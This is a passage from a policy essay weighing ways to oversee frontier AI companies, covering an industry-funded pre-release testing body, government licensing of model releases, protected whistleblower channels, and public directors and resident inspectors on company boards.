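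In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modeled on FINRA. Companies would submit models to it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding of such a body to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for the standards that define "safe." They would also tie funding to access in multiyear agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Changing who sits on the body's board would not solve these problems with funding and access.

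Licensing gives a government the most direct power, and the United States may already have an informal version. The June executive order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose it without authority from Congress. Yet ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI waited for the government's approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. The rules were still secret in October, as Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions*. A statute could require the government to publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Licensing releases would still not cover much of what a company does with its models internally.

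Protected channels let employees report a danger without risking their jobs. California's 2025 AI law requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel and, in most cases, to share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly reporting is frequent enough for a slow problem such as weak security, but far too infrequent for a warning raised two days before a release.

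A public director would work best alongside resident inspectors, who have no vote but see problems early and could help a director who may not know what to ask. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A public director could receive those findings without the company's redactions, put them on the board's agenda and require managers to respond in the minutes. Audits would also complement a public director's role, since Brundage and colleagues already want boards to receive the full reports. The safety team could use an urgent channel to the same director for problems that arise between meetings.

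A director appointed by the president would work poorly alongside a licensing system. Managers would assume that anything they told the director might reach the officials who decide on the company's next release, so they would share as little as possible.
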